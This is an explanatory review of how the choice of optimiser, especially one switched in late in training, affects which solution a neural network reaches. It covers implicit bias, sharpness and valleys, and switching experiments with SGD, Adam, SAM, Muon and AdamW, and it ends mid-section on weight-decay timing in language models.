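# How the optimiser used at the end of training shapes the neural network that results

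## Why the optimiser has a choice of solutions, and what counts as late training

A neural network is a function with a very large number of adjustable values, called parameters. It takes an input, such as a photograph or some text, and computes an output, such as a label or probabilities for the next word. The training loss measures how far the outputs are from the right answers, averaged over the training examples. An optimiser trains the network by starting from random parameter values and changing them slightly at each step to reduce this loss.

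Each step uses the gradient, which gives, for every parameter, how fast the loss rises as that parameter grows. Moving against the gradient lowers the loss if the move is short enough. The learning rate, written η, scales the move. Computing the gradient on all the data takes a lot of computation, so most optimisers use a batch, a small random sample of examples. The difference between the batch gradient and the full gradient is called the gradient noise.

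The loss of a large network can have many lowest points, so two optimisers can fit the same data equally well and still produce different networks. If the loss were shaped like a bowl, with one lowest point, the optimiser would affect only how long training takes.

### More parameters than data

If a model with two parameters predicts w₁ + 2w₂ for its only training example, and the target is 5, then every pair on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5 fits perfectly. Cooper (2018) generalised this in *The loss landscape of overparameterized neural networks*, proving that with n parameters and d examples, where n > d, the parameter settings with zero loss form a smooth surface of dimension n − d. Each training example imposes one equation on the parameters, and each equation removes one dimension. A network with a million parameters and 50,000 single-number targets would have a set of minima with 950,000 dimensions.

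The theorem assumes smooth neurons, may require an arbitrarily small change to the data, and does not guarantee that a zero-loss setting exists. Cooper adds that one does exist if the last hidden layer has at least as many neurons as there are examples. The theorem also does not guarantee that the surface is connected. *Geometry of the Loss Landscape in Overparameterized Neural Networks* (2021) examines this question for networks with just enough neurons to reach zero loss. Their minima are isolated points that differ only in the order of their neurons, and adding one neuron to each layer joins them all into a single connected set.

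Many settings perform well on the training data, but most of them do not generalise, meaning that they do poorly on new data (Vardi, 2022, *On the Implicit Bias in Deep-Learning Algorithms*). Yet networks trained in the ordinary way usually generalise well, so something in the training procedure must favour the better settings.

### Five update rules

Gradient descent uses the whole training set at each step: θ ← θ − η∇L(θ), where θ stands for all the parameters and ∇L for the gradient of the loss. Stochastic gradient descent (SGD) uses the same rule but computes the gradient on a batch.

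Adam, from Kingma and Ba (2014), in *Adam*, keeps two running averages for each parameter, one of its gradient g and one of g²:

m ← β₁m + (1 − β₁)g, v ← β₂v + (1 − β₂)g², θ ← θ − η m̂ / (√v̂ + ε).

The hats mark a correction for starting both averages at zero, and ε is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. The division cancels the scale of the gradient, so a parameter would take the same steps if all its gradients were a hundred times larger. It also limits each parameter's step to roughly η.

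Muon treats each weight matrix W as a whole. In the form that *NorMuon* (2025) gives, it takes three lines:

M ← μM + ∇L(W), O ← orth(M), W ← W − ηO.

A matrix's singular values are the factors by which it stretches space along different perpendicular directions. Orth sets every non-zero singular value of M to 1, so that weak directions in the accumulated gradient get as large a step as strong ones. In practice, about five rounds of matrix multiplication approximate this operation. Muon has become the main optimiser for the largest open language models, always alongside another optimiser. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes a model family that uses Muon for most modules and AdamW, a variant of Adam with weight decay, for the word embeddings, the output layer and some smaller parts.

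Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) computes two gradients per step:

θ ← θ − η∇L(θ + ρ∇L(θ)/‖∇L(θ)‖).

Sharpness-aware minimisation (SAM) moves the weights a short distance ρ in the direction that increases the loss fastest, computes the gradient there, and uses that gradient to update the original weights. The stochastic version uses the same batch to compute both gradients.

### Implicit bias and explicit regularisation

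Two of these rules reach different solutions on the line w₁ + 2w₂ = 5. With the loss ½(w₁ + 2w₂ − 5)² and both parameters starting at zero, the gradient is always a multiple of (1, 2), so gradient descent moves only along that direction and stops at (1, 2). This is the solution nearest to the start, and Vardi reports the same result for linear regression in general. Under Adam, the slope for w₂ is still twice the slope for w₁, but Adam's division cancels the factor of two (ignoring ε). Both parameters therefore take identical steps, and a run that converges ends at (5/3, 5/3). Both solutions have zero loss, but on the new input (1, 0), the gradient descent solution predicts 1 and the Adam solution predicts about 1.67.

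*How Does Sharpness-Aware Minimization Minimize Sharpness?* (Wen, Ma and Li, 2022) defines an optimiser's implicit bias as a preference for some minima over others that the loss function does not encode. An explicit bias comes from the objective, so every optimiser that minimises the objective shares it. The standard example is a penalty ½λ‖θ‖² on the size of the parameters, which leads any successful optimiser towards small ones. Implicit bias is more fragile, because even changing a hyperparameter such as the learning rate can alter it, as *Characterizing Implicit Bias in Terms of Optimization Geometry* (2018) points out.

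Weight decay has features of both explicit and implicit regularisation. It began as an ℓ2 penalty added to the loss, but modern training mostly uses a decoupled form, which Apte (2026), in *Scale Weight Decay and Train Better*, writes as W ← (1 − ηλ)W − ηU, where U is the optimiser's own update. The two forms are equivalent for plain SGD but not for AdamW or Muon, where decoupled decay corresponds to no simple ℓ2 term in the loss. Apte shows that on the one-parameter loss ½a(w − c)², gradient descent with constant decay converges to ac/(a + λ) instead of the minimum at c. With Muon, constant decay eventually holds every singular value of the weights to at most 1/λ, wherever the minimum lies. Most authors still class weight decay as explicit regularisation, as Rudoler, Tan and colleagues (2026) do in *Estimating Implicit Regularization in Deep Learning*, which is sensible because somebody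 chooses its strength. But the same λ can affect the weights differently under different optimisers, which matters whenever an experiment compares them "with everything else equal".

Rudoler and colleagues also offer a way to measure implicit bias. They suppose that the final parameters minimise the loss plus some hidden penalty R. The gradients of the loss and R must then cancel, so one can infer the gradient of R from the remaining gradient of the loss and fit a formula to it. The method recovers the known result that stopping gradient descent early acts like a penalty on squared weights. The researchers note that a good fit does not prove that the penalty would reproduce the original network.

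Optimisers can also be compared before the end of training. *The Anatomy of Implicit Bias* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares runs at equal training loss instead of equal time. In its controlled experiments, the effect of the learning rate then largely disappears, so the learning rate had mostly changed how far training had got by a given time. Changing the power to which an Adam-like rule raises v in its denominator (½ in Adam, 0 in SGD with momentum) still has an effect. So the choice of rule seems to affect the route training takes as well as its speed, at least in those settings.

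### Sharpness and valleys

Solutions of equal loss can differ in how steeply the loss rises around them. The Hessian, the square table of the loss's second derivatives, measures this. Its entry in row i and column j is how fast the slope for parameter i changes as parameter j moves. Its eigenvectors are perpendicular directions in parameter space, and its eigenvalues are the curvatures along them. At the minima in Cooper's theorem, d eigenvalues are positive and the other n − d are zero, because moving along the set of minima leaves the loss unchanged.

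Sharpness summarises the positive eigenvalues in one number, usually the largest eigenvalue, which is the curvature in the worst direction. Other measures are the trace, which is the sum of the eigenvalues, and the Frobenius norm, which is the square root of the sum of their squares. These measures can rank minima differently. A minimum with a single positive eigenvalue of 10 is sharper by the largest eigenvalue than one with three eigenvalues of 6, but less sharp by the trace, which is 10 for the first and 18 for the second. According to Wen and colleagues, a small displacement of length ρ from a minimum raises the loss by about ½ρ² times the largest eigenvalue if it is in the worst direction, and by about ½ρ² times the trace divided by the number of parameters if its direction is random.

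A valley is a region of low loss in which a straight line can join two solutions without the loss rising along it. This is stricter than requiring the minima to be connected, because a connected set of minima may bend. If the loss does rise along the line, the height of the rise is the barrier. *Neural network optimization strategies and the topography of the loss landscape* (2026) compared SGD with L-BFGS, a method that estimates curvature from past gradients. It found lower barriers between SGD solutions than between L-BFGS solutions, which were sharper and further apart.

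Pascanu, Lyle and colleagues (2025) argue in *Optimizers Qualitatively Alter Solutions And We Should Leverage This* that the optimiser affects what a network learns as well as how fast it learns. They describe training as a short opening stage, in which the parameters jump between basins, followed by a much longer stage inside a single, roughly bowl-shaped basin. They attribute much of the optimiser's influence to these jumps. If that is right, changing the optimiser late in training can only affect which solution training reaches within the basin that early training has already fixed. How much the solutions within a basin differ is an open empirical question.

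### A model with two parameters

A very small network makes these ideas concrete. It multiplies its input by u and then by v, and it has one training example, with input 1 and target 1. Its loss is

L(u, v) = ½(uv − 1)².

The minima form the curve uv = 1, which has one branch where both parameters are positive and one where both are negative. On the curve, the Hessian has v² and u² on its diagonal and 1 off the diagonal, so its determinant is u²v² − 1 = 0. The eigenvalue along the curve is therefore 0, and the other is u² + v². Because only one eigenvalue is non-zero, all three measures of sharpness equal u² + v². Sharpness is 100.01 at (10, 0.1), 4.25 at (2, ½) and 2 at (1, 1), the flattest point of the positive branch.

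Gradient descent with very small steps keeps u² − v² constant, so where it ends depends on where it starts. From (2, 0) it arrives near (2.06, 0.49), where the sharpness is 4.47, rather than at the flattest point. Adding an explicit penalty ½λ(u² + v²), with λ between 0 and 1, favours flatter solutions because squared parameter size equals sharpness on this curve. The penalised minimum is at u = v = √(1 − λ), which is slightly off the curve and near its flattest point when λ is small.

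The curve also shows why the definition of a valley needs a tolerance for rises in loss. The loss rises to 0.16 at the midpoint of the straight line from (2, ½) to (½, 2), even though the curve joins these points at zero loss. The rise is negligible between points close together on the curve. The straight line from (1, 1) to (−1, −1) passes through the origin, where the loss is ½, and these two minima are in separate valleys under any definition.

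Every point on the curve computes the same function, because the output is uv times the input and uv is constant along the curve. We can therefore use the model to study how an optimiser moves among minima, but not to test whether flat minima generalise better.

### Three meanings of "late"

Researchers use "late in training" for three different periods, and often do not say which.

In most of the theory, late means after the training loss is close to its minimum. *What Happens after SGD Reaches Zero Loss?* (Li, Wang and Arora, 2021) studies this period, when the parameters have reached the set of minima and gradient noise can move them slowly along it. The distance moved per step is proportional to η², where η is the learning rate, so noticeable movement takes on the order of 1/η² steps. Classifiers usually use cross-entropy loss, which *The Implicit Bias of Gradient Descent on Separable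 Data* (2017) notes has no finite minimum when the data can be separated perfectly, because the loss approaches zero only as the outputs grow without limit. For such a network, late can only mean after it classifies every training example correctly, or after the loss drops below some chosen level.

In work on language models, "late training" more often means the learning-rate decay, the planned lowering of η at the end. *Pretraining Data Scale Reverses the Muon-AdamW Fine-Tuning Gap* (2026) uses a warmup-stable-decay schedule for all its models. This schedule raises η, holds it constant for most of the run and lowers it only at the end, so the late phase has a definite first step. Apte's experiments use a cosine schedule, in which η falls smoothly from soon after the start to a tenth of its peak, so any starting point chosen for the late phase is arbitrary.

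The last meaning of "late training" is the final share of the step budget. In *Sharpness-Aware Minimization Efficiently Selects Flatter Minima Late in Training* (2024), Zhou, Wang and colleagues switch from SGD to SAM at epoch 175 of 200 (an epoch is one pass through the data) in one image-classification run. *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* (2026) includes 15,000-step language-model runs that switch from Muon to AdamW at various points between steps 10,000 and 14,000.

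Results for one of these periods need not hold for another, and language models are the clearest case. A large language model typically sees most of its data once. By Apte's figures, DeepSeek-V4-Pro has 1.6 trillion parameters and trained on 32 trillion tokens (words or pieces of words), or about 20 predictions per parameter. Cooper's theorem requires more parameters than predictions. Text is also not fully predictable, so even an ideal model would keep a positive loss and never reach the period "after zero loss", however long it trained. Apte's largest model, with 932 million parameters, reached a best validation loss of 2.675 under standard weight decay, which means it gave the correct next token a probability of about 7% (as a geometric mean).

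Gradient noise also differs between this theory and language model training. When a network fits every example exactly under squared loss, each example's gradient is zero, so sampling batches adds no noise. Li and colleagues' main example therefore adds random errors to the labels to maintain the noise. In a language model, gradients still vary between batches at the last step. The learning rate η also usually decays late in training, and if it falls tenfold, a drift proportional to η² slows a hundredfold when few steps remain. A theorem about many steps at a small constant learning rate is therefore of little use for describing the decay phase.

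In small image experiments, all three periods can coincide. By epoch 175 of 200, a network has normally fitted nearly all its training images, and under common schedules its learning rate is already low. Changing the optimiser at that point may have a large effect, but one such run is not enough to determine which kind of lateness caused it.

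## Experiments that change the optimiser part-way through training

In a switching experiment, researchers train a network with one optimiser up to a chosen point and with a different one after that. If two runs share their starting weights, batch order and settings, they are identical until one switches, so any difference between the finished networks comes from what happened after that point.

If a network trained with SGD and then briefly with SAM turns out as well as one trained with SAM throughout, a late switch is enough to get SAM's benefit. Early training could still matter, because every run in the comparison had a good early phase, and a late switch might not fix a network that had a bad one. The result also does not explain why the switch works, because switching to SAM changes the direction of every step, the sharpness at which the optimiser can settle and the final training loss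 all at once. Training with SAM first and then SGD tests whether the effect of early SAM survives a change of optimiser.

### Switching from Adam to SGD

Adam lowers the loss quickly at first, but on many image tasks of the 2010s, SGD eventually produced a better classifier. In *Improving Generalization Performance by Switching from Adam to SGD*, Keskar and Socher (2017) tried to get both advantages by starting with Adam and then switching to SGD. Some teams in machine translation and image recognition had already made this switch by hand.

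The experiment trained DenseNet, an image-recognition network, on CIFAR-10, a collection of 60,000 small photographs in ten classes. Training with SGD gave a test error (the share of new images misclassified) of about 5%, and training with Adam gave about 7%. A run that switched from Adam to SGD after 10 epochs ended close to SGD's result. A run that switched after 80 epochs ended at about 6.5%, although more than half the run remained (the companion runs lasted 200 epochs). The long period of SGD did not remove the effect of 80 epochs of Adam, which counts against any general rule that the last optimiser decides the outcome.

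Keskar and Socher then automated the choice of moment. At each step, their method compares Adam's step p with the gradient g and computes

γ = (p·p) / (−p·g),

which is the learning rate at which SGD's step, projected onto the direction of Adam's step, would equal it. Once γ agrees with its own running average, training switches to SGD at that averaged rate. In seven of eight CIFAR runs this happened within the first 19 of 300 epochs, and in the eighth at epoch 24. The method therefore mostly tested early switches, and its success on images says little about late ones. On small language models the switch came after epoch 180, and the results were about as good as Adam's, which was the better optimiser there anyway.

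In the same paper, accuracy on Tiny ImageNet, a set of photographs in 200 classes, fell from 80% to 52% immediately after the switch, then recovered to a better peak than Adam's. A switch very close to the end of training could therefore look worse than it is, because the run would stop before the network recovered. In preliminary CIFAR-10 runs, switching back from SGD to Adam at the end of 300 epochs gave slightly better results, which does not fit the idea that it is simply better to finish with SGD.

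Wang and Wiens (2020), in *AdaSGD*, questioned whether switching optimisers is necessary. They gave SGD a single global learning rate that adapts during training, and reported that this combined the benefits of Adam and SGD on several datasets. If so, part of the gain from switching may have come from better step sizes rather than from the change of update rule.

### SAM first or SAM last

Andriushchenko and Flammarion (2022), in *Towards Understanding Sharpness-Aware Minimization*, switched between SGD and SAM during training to find out when SAM has its effect. They trained two sizes of ResNet, another standard image network, on CIFAR-10 and on CIFAR-100, which has 100 classes, for an unusually long 1,000 epochs. On CIFAR-10, using SGD throughout gave a test error of 4.75%, and using SAM throughout gave 3.94%, about 0.8 percentage points lower. Both optimisers fitted all the training images,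 with final training losses of 0.0013 for SGD and 0.0034 for SAM.

On CIFAR-100, switching from SGD to SAM for only the last tenth of training clearly lowered the test error. Networks that switched from SAM to SGD at any point in the first 70% of training did no better than networks that never used SAM. These results contradict the hypothesis that SAM matters only early in training, by steering the first updates towards a better minimum.

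The test error also changed smoothly as the switching point moved, without the jump one would expect if early SAM and early SGD led to separate minima. Andriushchenko and Flammarion concluded that the runs end at different points of one connected valley. They checked this on CIFAR-10 by measuring the loss along the straight line between an SGD network and the network obtained by finishing the same training with SAM, and found both in the same basin.

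However, the late SAM phase used a larger radius ρ than usual. The best values found in a search were 0.4 for CIFAR-10 and 0.2 for CIFAR-100, whereas 0.1 was best in most of the paper's other experiments. So these runs do not show that a short phase of SAM with the usual radius would have the same effect.

When Andriushchenko and Flammarion switched from SAM to SGD for only the final tenth of training, the network kept SAM's advantage, so SAM did not have to come last. Their theory, which covers a much simpler kind of network, also predicts that SAM's effect persists after a switch to SGD. However, it predicts that the effect grows with the training loss summed over the SAM steps. Because the loss is highest at the start, using SAM early should have a large effect, but it had little effect in the deep networks.

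### A few final epochs of SAM

Zhou and colleagues followed up on this observation by testing how short the SAM phase could be. They trained WideResNets, which are ResNets with wider layers, on CIFAR-10 and CIFAR-100, and trained VGG-16 and ResNet-20 on CIFAR-10. All runs in a comparison had the same initial weights, batch order and settings, and the researchers repeated each comparison with three to five random seeds. They used a radius of 0.05 throughout, the value that SAM's inventors recommend, so the late phase was no stronger than ordinary SAM.

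Using SAM for even a small part of training almost closed the gap to full SAM training. For the WideResNet on CIFAR-10, using SAM for only the last one to five of 200 epochs gave test error and test loss comparable to using it for all 200. Sharpness, measured as the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, also fell abruptly once training included any SAM. The paper reports these results only in plots, without exact figures.

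The test-performance pattern also held for squared loss, for two variants of SAM, and for small vision transformers trained with AdamW before the switch. The researchers could not compute the transformers' sharpness with their software, so the evidence for transformers covers only test performance.

Zhou and colleagues also found that the training loss rose steeply after the switch and then fell, which means that SAM pushed the network away from the minimum SGD had found. The new solution was still in the same valley, because the loss had no barrier along the straight line back to the SGD solution. The curvature along that line grew steadily towards the SGD end. The paper also proves theorems that predict this behaviour under simplifying assumptions.

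These results are good evidence that switching to SAM late in training is enough to change where a small image network ends up within its valley. The effect appears in several architectures, the design is clean, and the radius did not need special tuning. The results do not separate the effect of sharpness from SAM's other effects, because test error and sharpness fell together in every setting where both were measured.

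### When SGD has the last word

The reverse order, SAM followed by SGD, worked much less well. The WideResNets trained with SAM for the first 80% of the run and SGD for the rest still had substantially higher test error and sharpness than those trained with SAM throughout. For VGG-16 and ResNet-20, the gap stayed substantial until SAM's share of the run passed about 60%. Early SAM therefore had some effect in those two networks, but using SAM for most of a run helped less than using it for only the last few epochs.

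Zhou and colleagues also varied the radius of early SAM from 0.02 to 0.2 before switching to SGD. The radius made no significant difference to the final test error, even when SAM ran for the first 80% of training. It made a clear difference only when SAM ran to the end, where larger radii gave lower error.

A smaller experiment suggests why the benefit disappears. It trained a fully connected network on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with gradients computed on the full dataset, so there was no gradient noise. Under SAM, the sharpness stayed well below 2/η, the limit above which gradient descent with learning rate η becomes unstable. With a learning rate of 0.01, that limit is 200. After a switch to gradient descent, the sharpness climbed rapidly and then oscillated around 200, whether the switch came after 2,000, 5,000 or 10,000 steps. Gradient descent therefore moves from the flat solution found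 by SAM to a sharper one.

This seems to conflict with Andriushchenko and Flammarion's finding that SAM's benefit remains when training switches to SGD for the last tenth. The learning rates may explain the difference.

### The learning rate at the switch

Zhou and colleagues trained WideResNets for 200 epochs, starting at a learning rate of 0.1 and dividing it by 5 at epochs 60 and 120, which left it at 0.004 for the rest of training. They trained VGG-16 and ResNet-20 for 160 epochs, also starting at 0.1, and lowered the rate to 0.01 at epoch 80. The original ResNet recipe has another tenfold drop at epoch 120. Zhou and colleagues deliberately left out such later drops because the learning rate itself affects how sharp the solution is, so runs that switched optimiser at different epochs would no longer have been comparable.

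A switch at epoch 175 therefore took place 55 epochs after the last change in learning rate, so the experiment tested SAM at a constant low rate, after the decay had finished. An optimiser that takes over at the start of the decay runs at higher rates, so it can move the weights further, and it also controls how the network settles as the rate falls. A switch at the start of the decay could succeed where a switch after it fails, or the other way round.

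Andriushchenko and Flammarion also started with a learning rate of 0.1, and cut it tenfold halfway and three quarters of the way through training. The last 100 epochs therefore ran at 0.001, when the training loss was already close to zero. With such small steps and so little loss left to reduce, SGD may have been unable to move far from SAM's solution. In the experiments by Zhou and colleagues, SGD ran at 0.004 or 0.01 for the last fifth of training. This explanation also fits the CIFAR-100 result, because after every switch in the first 70% of training, SGD was already in use before the second drop. But neither paper tested the explanation by varying the final learning rate, and the runs also differed in length and architecture.

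### Adversarial training as the late change

Zhou and colleagues used the same design to study a different property, the ability to withstand manipulated images. Tiny changes to an image, often invisible to people, can make a network misclassify it. Adversarial training defends against this by altering the pixels of each training image over several gradient steps that raise the loss, then training the network on the altered image. In these experiments, no pixel value could change by more than 4/255 of its range.

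The robust error is the share of altered test images that the network gets wrong, and the natural error is the share of unaltered images it gets wrong. When a network switched from ordinary to adversarial training at epoch 180, its robust error dropped sharply and matched that of a network trained adversarially from the start. Its natural error rose only slightly. Networks that switched at other points were also nearly as robust as the one trained adversarially from the start, as long as the run included some adversarial training.

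The finding is useful in practice because adversarial training takes a lot of compute, but it is weaker evidence about implicit bias. Adversarial training changes the data, and therefore the loss, while the update rule remains SGD. Once the network trains on altered images, the loss directly penalises misclassifying them. The experiment shows that a network can learn robustness quickly at the end of training, but not that the optimiser influences which of several solutions with equal loss the network reaches.

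### A re-run on four image datasets

Later papers often assume the late-SAM result holds. *Revisiting Sharpness-Aware Minimization* (2026), for example, cites both studies in its account of how SAM works. Mastromichalakis (2026), in *Temperon*, repeated the comparison on four datasets with five seeds each. Every run trained a widened ResNet with 27.6 million parameters for 100 epochs.

The table gives the mean and standard deviation of the final test accuracy, in per cent, over the five seeds. Temperon, the paper's own recipe, uses SGD for 43 epochs and then SAM for 57. SAM's underlying optimiser is Muon instead of SGD, except on Tiny ImageNet, where it is still SGD. SVHN is a set of photographs of house numbers.

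| Dataset | SGD, then SAM for 57 epochs | SAM with SGD throughout | Temperon | SAM with Muon throughout |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | 96.88 ± 0.06 | 96.68 ± 0.05 | 96.95 ± 0.08 | 96.94 ± 0.08 |
| CIFAR-100 | 82.34 ± 0.11 | 82.32 ± 0.31 | 82.95 ± 0.34 | 82.92 ± 0.21 |
| SVHN | 97.98 ± 0.05 | 97.98 ± 0.04 | 98.07 ± 0.05 | 98.04 ± 0.03 |
| Tiny ImageNet | 70.20 ± 0.28 | 70.27 ± 0.32 | 70.03 ± 0.33 | 68.38 ± 0.19 |

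Late SAM tied with full SAM on three datasets and beat it by 0.20 points on CIFAR-10. This supports the view that SAM is unnecessary in the first 43% of training. It does not test the claim about a few final epochs, because the "late" phase was more than half of the run. The table also omits SGD without SAM, so it does not show how much full SAM improved on it.

The timing of SAM mattered as well as the amount. A CIFAR-100 run that spread SAM evenly over training reached 81.83% accuracy. Both runs that concentrated SAM in the second stage scored higher, although they used no more SAM in total.

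Two further runs on CIFAR-100 each changed one stage of Temperon. Replacing Muon with SGD in the second stage lowered accuracy by 0.85 points. Replacing the first stage's repeated learning-rate restarts with one smooth decay lowered it by 0.10 points, which is within the noise. The second-stage optimiser mattered more than the first-stage schedule. But the first stage always used SGD, so these runs don't show how much changing its optimiser would matter.

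Moving Temperon's switch from epoch 43 to epoch 80 was the closest thing to a test of a short final phase. Accuracy on CIFAR-100 was 82.49%, significantly below the result for SAM with Muon throughout, which takes more compute. Twenty epochs were therefore not enough to gain the full benefit of that combination. This does not contradict Zhou and colleagues, who kept SGD as the underlying optimiser, but it is a reason not to assume that their "few epochs" are enough for every pair of optimisers. Mastromichalakis also reports that switching in the middle of the learning-rate decay works less well than switching at its start.

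### Late SAM in a small language model

Mastromichalakis also trained GPT-2, an older language model, in its version with 124 million parameters, on 400 million tokens of Wikipedia text. The schedule was warmup-stable-decay, with the decay in the last 30% of steps. Muon was the main optimiser in all three runs, and the late-SAM run turned SAM on at the first step of the decay. The validation losses were:

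- 3.3182 without SAM
- 3.3101 with SAM throughout
- 3.3051 with SAM in the last 30%

Late SAM did slightly better than full SAM and took 29% less time. However, the experiment used only one seed, and the paper classes the difference of 0.005 between late and full SAM as noise. The whole benefit of full SAM was 0.008, which is hardly larger, so the runs cannot show whether late SAM recovers the benefit or SAM makes almost no difference here.

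In a second set of runs, the model made 20 passes over a subset of only 20 million tokens. SAM had a much larger effect here, but it raised the loss. The loss was 5.014 without SAM, 5.196 with SAM throughout and 5.198 with SAM only in the last 30% of training. These runs are better evidence than the main result that late and full SAM are equivalent, because the effect of SAM is about 90 times as large as the difference between the two SAM runs. They also show that late and full SAM can be equivalent even when SAM makes the model worse.

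The equivalence between late and full SAM was less exact when Mastromichalakis fine-tuned RoBERTa, a pretrained language model, on four language tasks. At a radius of 0.05, the average score was 80.5 without SAM, 79.5 with SAM throughout and 80.9 with SAM in only the last 30% of training. Full SAM did worse than no SAM on all four tasks, so late SAM may have beaten full SAM partly because it had less time to lower the scores. At a radius of 0.02, late SAM's lead over full SAM shrank on two of the three tasks that Mastromichalakis re-ran and disappeared on the third.

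### Switching between Muon and AdamW

For large language models, the choice of optimiser is usually between Muon and AdamW. Pretraining experiments in *Towards Understanding the Power and Limits of the Muon Optimizer* suggest that switching from Muon to AdamW can keep Muon's fast early progress and improve the last stage of training.

The paper's explanation does not establish how much of this improvement comes from changing the optimiser. Muon's steps do not shrink as the gradient does, so Muon overshoots near a good solution unless the learning rate falls. When the researchers trained a language model on a small collection of Shakespeare's writing, lowering the learning rate eased Muon's late stall without a change of optimiser, though it slowed early progress. Some of the gain from switching to AdamW could therefore come from taking smaller steps. Separating the two effects would require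 giving Muon and AdamW equally well-tuned learning-rate decays from the same checkpoint.

Zhao, Wertheimer and colleagues (2026), in *The Ephemeral Cost of Switching Optimizers Across LLM Training Stages*, show how easily the learning rate can mislead. They pretrained 1.2-billion-parameter models on about 24 billion tokens, using seven mixtures of AdamW and Muon. At each step, a mixture uses Muon's update with a fixed probability, from 0 (pure AdamW) to 1 (pure Muon), and AdamW's otherwise. They then continued training each model on the same kind of data with each of the seven mixtures, giving 49 combinations.

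The grid separates three effects. Averaging the results over the second-stage optimisers gives the effect of the first-stage optimiser, and vice versa. Whatever remains in a cell is due to that particular combination. If switching optimisers were harmful in itself, the remainders would be worse for pairs of different optimisers.

When Zhao and colleagues used the same learning rate for every combination of first and second optimiser, models that kept their original optimiser did better than the averages for each stage predicted. It was as though each optimiser left the network at a point that suited further training with that optimiser. This pattern disappeared when they tuned the learning rate separately for each combination, although using more Muon in either stage still lowered the final loss on average. Testing only one shared learning rate would have made the effect of a poorly chosen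 learning rate look like a lasting effect of the first optimiser.

The first-stage optimiser still mattered, and in one comparison it mattered more than the second-stage optimiser. Zhao and colleagues pretrained further models on about 193 billion tokens and fine-tuned them to follow instructions. Models pretrained with AdamW averaged 22.0 on six benchmarks after fine-tuning with AdamW and 21.9 after fine-tuning with Muon. Models pretrained with Muon averaged 24.7 after fine-tuning with AdamW and 27.6 after fine-tuning with Muon. However, pretraining accounted for nearly all of the training, and in the smaller runs Muon had reached a lower loss than AdamW by the end of pretraining. The difference may therefore reflect how much the models had learned by then, rather than which of several equally good solutions the optimiser had reached.

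## Experiments in which early training decides the outcome

The first optimiser had a lasting effect in Zhao and colleagues' language models, and older experiments found similar effects from other early choices. Since 2017, several groups have changed something at the start of training, reversed the change, and still found its effect in the finished network. If the effects of early choices generally persist like this, changing the optimiser late can only adjust a largely settled result. Most of these groups changed the data, the regularisation or the learning rate and kept the same optimiser throughout, so their results are only indirect evidence about implicit bias.

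### Blurred images at the start of training

In biology, a critical period is a time early in life when a temporary sensory problem, such as an untreated cataract, can permanently impair a skill. Achille, Rovere and Soatto (2017), in *Critical Learning Periods in Deep Networks*, looked for the same effect in image classifiers. They shrank each CIFAR-10 picture from 32×32 pixels to 8×8 and enlarged it again, which destroyed fine detail. The network trained on these blurred pictures for some number of epochs, then on clean ones for 160 more.

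If the blur lasted beyond the first 40 to 60 epochs, the network never caught up, and its final error was up to three times the normal level. When the researchers blurred the pictures for only 40 epochs, starting at different points in training, the damage was greatest when the blur began around epoch 30, and blurring late in training did little or no harm.

The type of damage also mattered. Networks recovered fully after a period of training on upside-down pictures or shuffled labels. Replacing the pictures with random noise did less lasting harm than blurring them, perhaps because networks learn from blurred pictures that fine detail is useless, but learn nothing about pictures from noise. The critical period also appeared with Adam and with a fixed learning rate, and it was more severe in deeper networks. *Critical Learning Periods Emerge Even in Deep Linear Networks* (2023) reproduced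 the critical period in entirely linear networks, where it depended mainly on depth and the structure of the data.

More recent work finds that early experience leaves traces, but the damage is less permanent than it first seemed. In *Lost but not erased*, Plantinga, Moore and colleagues (2026) trained speech recognition models on one language and then switched them abruptly to another. Traces of the first language survived, mainly in the earliest layers, and the models relearned it 14% faster than models that had never been trained on it. This advantage disappeared when the researchers replaced the earliest layers with those of a model that had never been trained on the first language.

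Pawlak (2025), in *On the Occurence of Critical Learning Periods in Neural Networks*, repeated the blur experiment on a ResNet-18 and then changed the learning rate. In the standard set-up, the rate falls by 3% every epoch, so a network trained on blurred pictures for 60 epochs starts training on clean ones at about 16% of the initial rate. When Pawlak reset the rate to its initial value at that point, the gap in accuracy almost closed. Larger reset values gave better recovery, and very small ones widened the gap. The decay cannot be the only cause, because Achille and colleagues also found a gap with a fixed rate, but a fixed rate can also be too low for recovery.

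However, Pawlak's networks trained for 160 clean epochs after the reset, as many as the comparison network had in its whole run. The experiment therefore shows that a network can recover from a bad start if it gets roughly a full training run again. It gives no reason to think a few final epochs would be enough.

### Weight decay and augmentation, early or late

*Time Matters in Regularizing Deep Networks* (Golatkar, Achille and Soatto, 2019) is the study closest to a switching experiment. The researchers trained two kinds of image network for 200 epochs and varied when they used weight decay and data augmentation (randomly cropping and mirroring the pictures). They turned one of these two regularisers off part-way, turned it on part-way, or used it for only 50 epochs.

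Stopping either regulariser after about 100 epochs did no measurable harm. With weight decay throughout, a ResNet-18 had a test error of about 5% on CIFAR-10. When weight decay started 50 epochs late, the error was about 7%, as high as with no weight decay, although 150 epochs remained. The size of the network's weights still changed after the late start, so the network was not stuck, but its test accuracy did not improve.

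The timing of data augmentation mattered much less. Applying it for 50 epochs helped about equally at any point in training, so the results do not support a general rule that regularisation must come early.

The weight-decay result also has a weakness, because late weight decay shrank the weights much less than early weight decay did. The shrinkage at each step is proportional to the learning rate, which fell by 3% per epoch. For each 50-epoch window, the table compares the gain in test accuracy with the window's share of a full run's shrinkage, calculated from the learning-rate schedule.

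| Epochs with weight decay | Share of the full run's shrinkage | Gain over no weight decay (percentage points) |
|---|---|---|
| 0–50 | 78% | 1.92 |
| 25–75 | 37% | 1.39 |
| 50–100 | 17% | 0.24 |

Weight decay helps less when it is applied in a later window, but it also shrinks the weights less there, because the learning rate has fallen. Only about 5% of the total shrinkage remains after epoch 100, so it is unsurprising that turning weight decay off then made no difference. A second schedule, which cut the learning rate tenfold every 60 epochs, also fails to separate timing from the amount of shrinkage. A constant learning rate would have separated them, but the networks trained with one did not train well enough to settle the question.

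### Timing at equal dose in language models

Arefin, Shwartz-Ziv and colleagues (2026), in *Delayed Effects of Temporary Weight Decay in Muon Pretraining*, ran a version of this test on language models trained with Muon. They kept the learning rate constant for the first 90% of steps, so a window of weight decay lasting 10% of training shrinks the weights by the same factor whether it starts at the first step or 60% of the way through.

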